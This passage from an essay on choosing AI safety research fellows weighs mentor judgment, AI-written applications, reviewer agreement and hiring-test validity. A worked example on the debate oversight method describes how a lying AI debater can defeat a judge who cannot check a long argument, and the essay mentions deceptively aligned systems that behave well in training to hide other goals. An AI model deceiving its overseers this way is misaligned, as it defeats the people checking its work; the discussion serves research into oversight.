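The skeptics' arguments better support changing what a verdict says and how long it applies. A mentor could write "has not yet found a question of their own after ten weeks, having started with no background" instead of "lacks research taste", and add a date after which nobody should rely on the verdict. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who nearly won don't conclude that trying again is pointless. A mentor can do the same in a short email. The encouragement has to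 be honest, because false hope could lead an applicant who was far from admission to waste another year.

Mentors can also reduce the effect of head starts. In the first week, each fellow could write two pages on why indifference fails to solve the shutdown problem. In the last week, they could write two pages on why a proposed solution to an unfamiliar problem of similar difficulty fails. A second mentor could read all the papers in random order, without knowing which came first. This would still be a noisy measure of improvement, but it wouldn't depend on a mentor's memory.

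The more ambitious answer is to give people more time. Benson-Tilsen has argued that promising young people should be able to get a year's salary, renewable for up to three years, to think about alignment from scratch. He thinks the field's funders rarely offer this. A MATS organizer replied that it sounded much like an exploratory PhD, which offers three to five years of funding and considerable freedom. Benson-Tilsen thought a PhD would suit only people who can ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor, because supervisors want students to publish work that others already value.

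Longer programs also have drawbacks. The researcher who defended Refine's record would feel comfortable running one only if it were flexible enough not to hold participants back compared with what they would do elsewhere. Each long place also uses money that could have funded several short ones, so the choice depends partly on how bad it is to waste a place compared with missing a good researcher. After the first year, someone has to decide whether to renew, probably based on another unfinished argument. They will have a year of drafts to compare it with, much more than a mentor has in week ten.

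## Can mentors tell insight from fluent writing?

A year of drafts helps only if the reader can tell a good draft from one that is just well written. A failed experiment exposes a weak idea however well the fellow writes, but a conceptual argument usually has no such test. A reader has to find the flaw, and may not look very hard while enjoying the prose.

Newcomers can also learn the field's vocabulary much faster than its ideas. Someone who reads alignment forums every evening for a month will know which terms belong together and which worry usually follows which proposal, and can write a page that uses every word correctly. A physics student who has learned only the words will probably get stuck on the first numerical exercise, but conceptual alignment research has few such exercises.

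### Two answers to one question

Suppose a mentor asks applicants about debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Two copies of a system argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. The mentor asks whether this still works when the judge can't follow the whole argument. One invented applicant writes:

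> Debate is a promising approach to scalable oversight, but its guarantees may fail as the capability gap between system and judge widens. A sufficiently capable system could be deceptively aligned, and distributional shift may expose failure modes that did not appear in training. A robust solution would therefore combine debate with interpretability, so that overseers can verify the system's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

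Another invented applicant writes:

> True answer needs maybe 200 steps and judge can read 10. Both AI know this. So liar only has to say "there is a mistake somewhere" and the honest one can not show all 200. Judge will believe who sounds more sure. We can make a rule, liar must say which part has the mistake, and then honest one defends only this part. But this part can be long also. I did not find out if this ends.

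The polished answer contains no errors and uses its terms correctly. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, a deceptively aligned system behaves well in training to hide other goals, and distributional shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. But every sentence would read just as well if the mentor replaced "debate" with almost any other method of supervision, so the answer contains almost nothing specific to debate.

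The clumsy answer describes a case in which the method fails, explains why, proposes a repair and finds the repair's weak point, so the mentor can carry on from there. If the honest side divides its 200 steps into ten parts of 20, the liar has to name one part. Dividing that part into ten again leaves pieces of two steps, which the judge can read, so the process ends in this case. A natural next question is what happens when the liar presents the long argument and the honest side knows that it is wrong but can't find the mistake.

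The mentor still can't conclude that the polished writer has no ideas about debate, because people who understand a subject also write like this when they are in a hurry. Broken English isn't a sign of depth either. The mentor has learned almost nothing about the polished writer and something about the other applicant, but may wrongly grade them as if both answers were equally informative.

### An actor's lecture

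A well-known experiment suggests that style can hide a complete lack of content. *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) describes how Donald Naftulin and two colleagues introduced an actor as "Dr. Fox" to groups of psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. The actor gave a funny, engaging and nonsensical lecture on game theory and the education of physicians, and the audiences rated him extremely favorably. The researchers concluded in 1973 that satisfied students may have only the illusion of having learned, though their experiment had no control group.

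Four decades later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to university students and added control groups. In some versions they left out the introduction that called Dr. Fox a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, or warned students that people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. The students still rated Dr. Fox favorably every time, including one class that had been taught game theory. But almost all of them said no when asked whether they had learned anything. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and its outcome as mixed.

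The useful finding for mentors is that the same people gave opposite verdicts depending on the question. "Was that a good conversation?" is close to the question the 1973 audiences answered. After each interview, a mentor could instead write down what they now believe about the problem that they didn't believe beforehand. This is only an analogy, since the students were judging a lecturer and not a beginner, but the exercise takes two minutes.

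A related experiment, summarized by Discover magazine, varied both how much content a lecture had and how seductive the delivery was. The researchers had 207 students rate the lecture and take a 26-question test. The ratings reflected differences in content only when the delivery was dull. When it was seductive, students rated lectures with little content about as highly as lectures with a lot. However, students scored better on the test after a seductive lecture. Explaining things well is a real skill, but an applicant's charm may make their other abilities harder to judge.

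### Meaningless equations and long words

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether readers give credit for mathematics they can't follow. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the research in each from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model and gave an equation. He had adapted the equation from a paper on reaction times, and its symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

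The meaningless equation raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points on average, a small effect compared with the variation among readers (the standard deviation was 21 points). The increase was 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social science, and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the equation lowered ratings by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read 10 to 100. So general reading experience did not help, although training in the relevant subject may have.

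Eriksson cautions that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between the groups. He also cites a similar 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Eriksson's readers earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and a mentor choosing a fellow will read more carefully.

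A theory mentor trained in mathematics would probably not be impressed by Eriksson's equation. But conceptual alignment research mixes mathematics with philosophy, and few mentors are expert in both. A philosopher reading a fellow's lemma is as poorly equipped to judge it as Eriksson's social scientists were to judge his equation, and a mathematician may be equally impressed by a confident paragraph about the nature of agency. It would help to have the mathematics and the philosophy in a draft each read by someone trained in that subject. But this doesn't protect against a correct theorem that has little to do with the problem, which is probably a more common fault in serious applications than nonsense.

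Needlessly difficult language seems to have the opposite effect. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, ran five experiments on Stanford undergraduates. In one, 71 students read an excerpt from an application essay for graduate study in English, either in its original form or with a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by the longest synonym Oppenheimer could find in a thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the original, −0.17 with a third of those words replaced, and −2.1 with all of them replaced.

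The evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer suggests. He reports the effect as significant at the 5 percent level, but the statistic he gives (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The other experiments had 27 to 85 participants, and several of their results are also borderline.

Still, two of his other experiments are relevant to mentors. In one, 39 students read a paragraph by Descartes in either a simple or a complex translation and rated the author's intelligence. Half knew who had written it, and the others thought the author was anonymous. The simpler translation raised the rating by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but knowing that the author was Descartes raised it by about 1.7. A mentor who has already heard that an applicant is brilliant may therefore be biased more by that reputation than by the prose.

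In the other, students rated an author as less intelligent when the essay was in a hard-to-read font (4.04 against 4.50), although they knew the author had not chosen it. The clumsy answer about debate would presumably lose marks in the same way, because it takes more effort to read.

Oppenheimer's and Eriksson's results may be consistent if readers mark down a text that is needlessly hard to read but give credit when they think the subject itself is hard. The polished answer about debate would then benefit in both ways, because it is easy to read and its technical terms make its subject seem hard.

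Style can be informative. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* examined 299 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, and found that a study's wording helped to predict whether it would replicate, even after controlling for its design, results and authors. Replicable studies tended to use detailed, confident and transparent language. This fits the debate example, where the useful details are the 200 steps and the ten the judge can read. But professional researchers wrote those studies about work they had done, and an applicant can now get confident and detailed language from a machine.

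### When a tailored letter costs nothing

Until recently, a careful piece of writing at least showed that someone had spent time on it. Economists call this a costly signal. It is evidence of ability if able people find it so much easier to produce than others do that only they think it worth the trouble. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to one such signal when language models made it almost effortless to produce.

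Galdin and Silbert used 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs that employers posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants name a price and send a short proposal, which works much like a cover letter. They had a language model score how well proposals fit the job description, then compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

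Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the same advantage was worth $14.85. Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. In the earlier period, applicants who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, time spent still predicted a good result, but tailoring did not. Among applicants who used the website's own AI writing tool, those who spent less time sent better-tailored text.

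To estimate how this affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market without any written signals. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These figures assume that text carries no information at all, which was not quite true for real employers.

These were small jobs, and the average proposal before ChatGPT took about a minute and a half, so a machine could easily match it. A written answer to a mentor's question may take 20 hours, and its ideas are harder to fake than the attention shown in a short proposal. But a mentor who picks a weaker fellow has nothing to offset the loss, whereas employers in the simulation lost almost nothing overall, because wages fell by about as much as worker quality did.

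By mid-2024, proposals on Freelancer.com varied more in their tailoring scores than they had before ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 4.63 compared with 2.96, probably because some applicants used AI to write them and others didn't. While this lasts, a mentor who reads for polish will partly be selecting for the use of AI. Applications could become fairer if AI made everybody's prose good, because no mentor could then be swayed by it.

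### AI-written applications to MATS

Fellowships now receive a lot of such text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 selection, used scores from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Of the 2,104 applicants whose answers were long enough to score, 772 (37 percent) had at least one answer that Pangram flagged as AI-written.

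Pangram flagged about a third of the answers written for the empirical track and about half of those for technical governance. Some applicants also sent two writing samples, and Pangram flagged only 7 percent of one and 12 percent of the other. Those samples were presumably older work. If so, a mentor who wants to see how somebody writes and thinks might do better to ask for something they wrote before applying. The analysis lists no answers from the theory track, so the rate there is unknown.

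Applicants whose text was flagged as AI-written did somewhat worse. Nearly all applicants had to explain the reasoning behind their choices. Mentors ranked 9.7 percent of the 1,546 applicants whose explanation Pangram scored as human, and 5.1 percent of the 430 whose explanation it flagged. A person's highest Pangram score predicted who was ranked only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.574). The analysis can't separate the effect of mentors disliking AI-written text from that of applicants using AI because they had less to say.

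Still, mentors ranked about 22 of the 430 people with a flagged explanation. A program that automatically rejected flagged applications would have lost all of them, and some of the flags were probably mistakes. According to the analysis, Pangram gives false positives, especially for people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly to correct their English. The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of questions an applicant answers. If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of human texts and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five answers for almost 10 percent of honest applicants.

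In the same cohort, some applicants to the empirical track took a test of research taste. According to the unsigned analysis, graders labeled 24 of the 393 test-takers "Cheated". These 24 scored 64.2 on average, while the 55 people in the top tier scored 64.4 and those in the next tier 53.2, so graders could not have told applicants who misused AI from the best applicants by score alone.

The graders' label mattered a lot. Mentors ranked three of the 24 people labeled as cheating, or about one in eight. The rate was the same for the lowest tier and nearly half for the top tier. But these figures don't cover people who cheated without being caught. If graders caught only half of those who cheated, another 24 went unlabeled, and if they also scored around 64, they could make up a large part of the 55 people in the top tier. The test was for experimental research, but there is no obvious reason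 why a written test for theorists would be safer.

### Questions nobody could rehearse

A mentor can get around both polished writing and AI help by asking for something the applicant could not have prepared, most simply a new example. The mentor might ask the applicant who wrote the polished answer about debate for a specific question on which the liar would win, then for one on which the honest side would win even though the judge knows just as little. Many people have a stock example ready for the first request, so the mentor learns more from the second.

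Galdin and Silbert's data give this some indirect support. They scored proposals on how closely each engaged with the particular job and on general qualities, such as correct English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay substantially more for engagement with the job, but their willingness to pay for the general qualities was not distinguishable from zero. Specific text was informative as long as it took effort to produce, and asking for an example on the spot requires that effort again.

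The mentor could also change an assumption and ask what else changes. Suppose the two copies of the AI system can secretly cooperate, or the judge can read all 200 steps but forgets the early ones. Someone who understands how debate works will say that cooperation destroys the method, because it relies on each copy trying to expose the other, but might call a forgetful judge a milder problem, since the debaters can remind the judge. Someone who knows only the vocabulary will often repeat the same general worries whatever the mentor changes. Eriksson's equation would have failed this test, because nothing else in the abstract depended on it.

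No experiment described here tests whether this question works on people. The case for it rests on the idea that understanding an argument includes knowing which parts support which others. Peer and Babad's results give some reason to think that a mentor's knowledge alone is not enough, since even the class that had been taught game theory rated Dr. Fox favorably.

A mentor can grade a fellow's predictions without judging prose. Before a fellow reads about Cullen and colleagues' coin-collecting agents, the mentor could ask what such an agent will do when the longer game offers ten times as many coins. A fellow who only knows the slogan "the agent doesn't resist shutdown" may well not expect the agent to keep choosing the short game about half the time. The mentor could also have the fellow write down, before each meeting, which objection the fellow expects the mentor to raise.

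Few conceptual claims produce predictions that anyone can check within ten weeks, though, and a handful of predictions proves little. Someone who guesses at random on five yes-or-no predictions will get at least four right about 19 percent of the time. The fellow may also have read the answer somewhere. Predictions are more useful for identifying a confident fellow who is usually wrong than for ranking several good fellows.

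These questions work best in a live conversation, such as an oral defense, where the mentor can follow up on a vague reply. An applicant on a video call could still read out a model's suggestions. A mentor who suspects this can ask the applicant to draw the argument on paper and hold it up, or interrupt mid-sentence to ask for the reason behind a claim.

But Dr. Fox gave his lecture in person, and conversation exposes mentors to the same personal appeal that won over his audiences. Oppenheimer notes that his results cover only written text and may not apply to speech. If the ratings in the experiment with 207 students are any guide, mentors will be worst at telling apart the applicants they most enjoy talking to. Mentors can partly correct for this by grading each reply as it comes, on whether it named a case, changed the right conclusion or got the prediction right, and giving an overall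 rating only at the end. Otherwise a good general impression can raise every separate grade, which psychologists call the halo effect.

### Slow speakers and second-language writers

These checks are unfair to some good researchers. Someone who needs a long time to think of a counterexample will seem to have no ideas in a 20-minute call, though conceptual research rarely requires quick answers. An applicant speaking in a second language has to understand the changed assumption, work out its consequences and find the English words for them, all at once. In both cases the mentor hears a long pause and can't tell whether the applicant is still working out an answer or has no idea.

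Written answers avoid this, but readers mark down text that takes effort to read, which penalizes the same people. Telling mentors to make allowances may not solve the problem. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an application essay printed either normally or by a printer low on toner. Those with the low-toner copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer attributes this to people overcorrecting when they can see an irrelevant reason for the difficulty. If that is right (and 27 students is a small sample), a mentor who consciously allows for an applicant's English might be too generous, or generous only to those whose accent they notice.

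Changing the interview conditions is probably better than relying on the mentor to adjust for fluency. The mentor can ask the question at the start of the call, leave the applicant alone with paper for 20 minutes with the camera on, and then discuss the answer. This removes most of the advantage of quick speakers and still leaves little time to get help. Applicants could also type their replies in the call's text chat, or answer in their own language if another mentor speaks it. At the end, the mentor can ask for one more thought by email the next day. An AI system could have written that email, so it should count in the applicant's favor only if they can defend it in a short second call.

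A program could reduce the influence of fluency by having a model rewrite every written answer in the same plain English before anyone grades it. The clumsy answer about debate would lose its grammatical errors, and the fluent one would lose some of its polish and look rather short. But the model might also repair the reasoning, for example by adding that the process of dividing the argument does end, when the applicant had honestly said they didn't know. Each applicant would have to check the rewritten version, and graders would need access to the original when something in the rewrite seemed too good.

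## Do judges of conceptual work agree with one another?

Two mentors might grade the same answer differently even if every answer were written in the same plain English. A mentor who shares Thorstad's doubts about the shutdown problem, for instance, will see less value in a new lemma about it than one who does not. If neither has made a mistake, there is no single verdict on the fellow who proved the lemma for a test to predict.

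Disagreement between mentors also limits how strongly a test can correlate with their ratings. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellows correlate at 0.3, a test that perfectly measured what the mentors agree on would correlate with one mentor's ratings at only about 0.55. A more realistic test, which correlates with that shared part at 0.5, would correlate with one mentor's ratings at about 0.27.

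This limit does not apply if the same mentor sets the test, grades it and later rates the fellow, because the mentor's peculiarities affect both scores. Such a test can have high predictive validity mostly because the mentor's taste is stable.

Nobody seems to have published a study in which several mentors independently rated the same conceptual work. The closest evidence comes from reviewers of machine learning papers and of grant applications.

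### Two committees for the same paper

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and disagreed on 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

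The NeurIPS 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, having two committees each review the same 882 papers without telling them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0 percent of the papers, compared with the 35.1 percent expected if they had accepted the same share at random. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59.

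Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs of the disagreeing committees each other's reviews. In 48 percent of the replies, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or close prior work that the other had missed. A second mentor would help catch such errors, but would help less when mentors disagree about whether a correct result matters.

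Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Strictness accounted for a small part of the variation in scores, and personal opinion accounted for about half of the rest.

Cortes and Lawrence don't think chairs should try to remove all disagreement between reviewers. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers must make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence prefer that they make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. Likewise, a newcomer with an unusual idea has a better chance with five mentors who disagree than with five who share a blind spot.

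### Grant reviewers

Judging a grant application is closer to judging a fellow, because the reviewer has to predict how unfinished work will turn out. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's procedure. The study found no agreement among reviewers in either their scores or their written critiques. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from one another in how they did this. Two mentors could likewise see the same flaws in a draft, and one could give it a 7 and the other a 4.

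Discussion increased agreement within panels but did not bring panels into agreement with one another. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After they had talked, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Two mentors who discuss a fellow before writing their ratings will therefore probably agree, and a program learns much more if they write first.

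The finding of no agreement probably understates how much reviewers agree. NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, some only after revision, so the study tested only whether reviewers could tell good from excellent. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, showed the effect of such a narrow range using 72 applications to a different program, each scored by three reviewers. Over all 72, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the best applications, the estimate was low and sometimes zero. The same range restriction affects ratings of fellows.

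How well judges agree also depends on what they judge. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH applications, all of which NIH eventually funded. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of about 0.2, and they estimated that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications, but it would take at least 17 of them to reach 0.5 on the significance of the research. A mentor of conceptual work usually has little to count and has to judge significance.

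The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers, so a program would gain little by correcting for those tendencies. Experts chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

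Judges of conceptual work have fewer experiments to point to, but they may not agree any less than these reviewers did. In an earlier Austrian study that Hesselberg and colleagues describe, reviewers were more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among expert reviewers of European research proposals. But many of those proposals had high scores, and reviewers can all score proposals near the top of the scale without agreeing on their order.

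### Four ratings that move together

MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment, which presumably means how far the fellow shares the program's goals. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026), part of the same unsigned analysis of MATS data, examined how much these ratings differ from each other. It computes the weighted sum of the four ratings that accounts for the most variation among fellows. This sum would account for about 25 percent of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and all of it if they were identical.

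In four successive cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows, a weighted sum of the ratings, with roughly equal weights, accounted for 62, 60, 66 and 69 percent of their variance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings. A fellow whose mentor rates their proofs highly will usually also get a high rating for mission alignment.

The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, but there are at least two other explanations. The qualities themselves may be correlated, since someone who learns quickly will pick up both a technical field and the arguments about AI risk. Or some mentors may be generous and others strict. A generous mentor gives high marks on all four scales, so the ratings would be correlated even if that mentor distinguishes carefully between the four qualities. Comparing fellows only with others under the same mentor would help separate these explanations,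 but many mentors have only two or three fellows.

A second pattern in the four ratings, unrelated to the general one, accounted for 21 to 23 percent of the variation in every cohort. The written conclusions give 10 to 15 percent, which contradicts the analysis's table. The warning against interpreting this pattern with so few fellows is justified, but mentors may be distinguishing two qualities rather than one.

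The same data might show directly whether mentors agree. Some fellows had more than one evaluation, and the analysis averaged these instead of comparing them. The comparison would be easy, but evaluators who had worked together and discussed the fellow might agree for the same reason that the NIH panels did.

### Research plans

Reviewers also grade fellows' research plans (abbreviated SRP and FRP). *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, compared these grades with the combined mentor rating. In three successive cohorts, the correlations were 0.23 (72 fellows), 0.11 (98) and 0.06 (86). The grades were also nearly uncorrelated with whether fellows later published (−0.03 to 0.08).

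The apparent decline may be chance. With this many fellows, each figure could easily be off by 0.1, and the average over all 256 is about 0.13. MATS also changed the grading scheme between cohorts, so the later grades may measure something that mentors don't assess, such as how much a project would reduce risks from AI.

Plan grades and mentor ratings might also both be accurate but measure different things. A grader reads one document, while the mentor has seen the fellow abandon two earlier versions of it. Both measures could also be noisy. If each had a reliability of 0.3, they would correlate at only 0.3 even if they measured exactly the same quality, and a correlation of 0.13 would mean that the underlying qualities correlate at about 0.43.

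The analysis concludes that mentor ratings are a more accurate measure of whether a fellow did well than plan grades are. The low correlation between the two can't show this, because it would be just as low if the plan grades were accurate and the mentors were wrong. Anyone trying to predict mentor ratings from information available at admission has the same problem.

### Forecasts that someone could check

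In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors which career outcomes each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of 56 fellows, the mentors thought 43 (77 percent) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 (41 percent) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine (16 percent) could found a new AI safety organization.

These are among the few mentor judgments that later events could test, and the year ended in 2025. MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparison with what the fellows went on to do. The wording would make a comparison hard to interpret, because a fellow who never wrote a paper may not have wanted to. The clearest test would be whether the 43 published more often than the 13 whose mentors were less hopeful.

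Mentors may be too optimistic about their mentees' work, since a mentor is often nearly a co-author. Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70 percent chance of acceptance, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, when the real rate was about 26 percent. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Mentors could make better forecasts by giving the probability of an event whose outcome can be clearly determined. For a theorist, they might estimate the probability that a researcher outside the stream will publish a reply to the theorist's argument within two years. If a mentor from another stream independently forecast the same event, the program could measure agreement immediately and accuracy later.

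### Who chooses the judges

Many disagreements about fellows begin as disagreements about agendas, and MATS has to take a position on these when it chooses mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and together wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit only 80 fellows. It asked 12 advisors to rate the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own fields, and the median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly to counter suspected biases in its sample of advisors.

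Average ratings hide disagreement between advisors. An applicant whom two advisors rate 9 and 3 gets the same 6 as one whom both rate 6, although the first may be pursuing an agenda that half the field thinks is important and half thinks is hopeless. MATS published how many ratings applicants received, but not how much each applicant's ratings varied. Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, so most of the advisors who rated a mentor in that area probably worked on something else.

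MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, who then choose fellows. A commenter on its description objected that outsiders could not check the chain using summary statistics about anonymous advisors, and MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors. Because advisors choose the mentors, a theory mentor's high rating of a fellow partly reflects which theoretical agendas the advisors found plausible that year.

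### Do judges at least agree about the weakest work?

Some evidence suggests that experienced people can still recognize hopeless work, even if they disagree about the best. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined whether pairs of reviewers put grant applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding cutoff. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones. Greater expertise made no difference.

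Agreement rates can mislead, because judges who reject most submissions will often reject the same ones by chance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had an 85 percent chance of rejection by the other, and a paper that one accepted had a 49 percent chance of acceptance by the other. Random choices would have given 77 and 23 percent. Both results are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the two fractions will always be equal when there is a single cutoff for acceptance.

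Moving the cutoff is a better test. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if committees chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Committees agreed much more than chance would predict when they accepted between a quarter and a third of papers, but hardly more than chance when they picked the top 3 percent, where they agreed on only three papers. Any noisy score is less reliable at an extreme cutoff, and the choice of papers to highlight also depended on how many people would find them interesting. Still, the result fits the claim that judges agree least about the best work. The table doesn't cover the bottom tenth, so it can't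 confirm that judges agree about hopeless work.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 review scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. However, 0.22 is a weak correlation, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations also partly measure popularity rather than quality. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), which Cortes and Lawrence suspect reflects clear writing.

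A program could use this by having two mentors independently list the applicants they would certainly not admit, and rejecting only those on both lists. Pier's team suggested a similar approach for grants, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and a lottery chooses among the rest. This helps less with fellows in week ten, because admission has already removed most of the people two mentors would have agreed on.

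## What studies of hiring and graduate admission show about short assessments

Employers have checked for decades whether hiring scores predict later job performance, with far more people than any fellowship admits. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, the best known, gave a predictive validity for each of 19 methods. Work samples (short tasks taken from the job), cognitive tests and structured interviews were near the top, all above 0.5. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against an agreed standard, while an unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation.

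In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of these figures were much too high. The table gives the estimates for the methods closest to what mentors do. Its last column shows how many of every 100 candidates who score in the top half on the method would also perform in the top half on the job, again assuming bell curves.

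| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Also in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | not revised | |
| Reference check | 0.26 | not revised | |

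The job tryout is this literature's nearest equivalent to a trial period, but its figure of 0.44 comes from one 1972 technical report on hiring in the petroleum industry. Sackett and colleagues had no information about it except the average, so nobody can now check the figure when it is cited in favor of trial periods. They also lacked the information to re-estimate reference checks.

### How a correction raised the estimates

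The 1998 figure for cognitive tests started as an observed correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings, which researchers then adjusted twice. The first adjustment, which most researchers in the field accept, allows for error in the ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. No test can predict a supervisor's mistakes, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between supervisors' ratings. Using 0.6 for that correlation raises the 0.28 to 0.36.

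The other adjustment, for range restriction, raised 0.36 to 0.51. It depends on how much less employees' scores vary than applicants' scores. Hunter, the original analyst, had no applicants' scores, so he used the pooled scores of workers from many different jobs instead. From these he estimated that scores within a job were 67 percent as spread out as applicants' scores.

Sackett and colleagues think that a spread as low as 67 percent is close to impossible, because the employers had not used the test to hire these people. In most such studies, researchers give a test to current employees and compare the scores with ratings. If the employer hired those people by interview, for example, this narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the interview and the test favor the same people. Hiring the top 30 percent on the test reduces the spread of scores to 52 percent of what it was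 among applicants. Hiring the top 30 percent on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test reduces it only to 90 percent. A reduction to 67 percent would require a hiring method that correlated at least 0.8 with the test, and the highest correlations the team could find between different methods were about 0.5. A later series of 264 similar studies found a spread of 94 percent.

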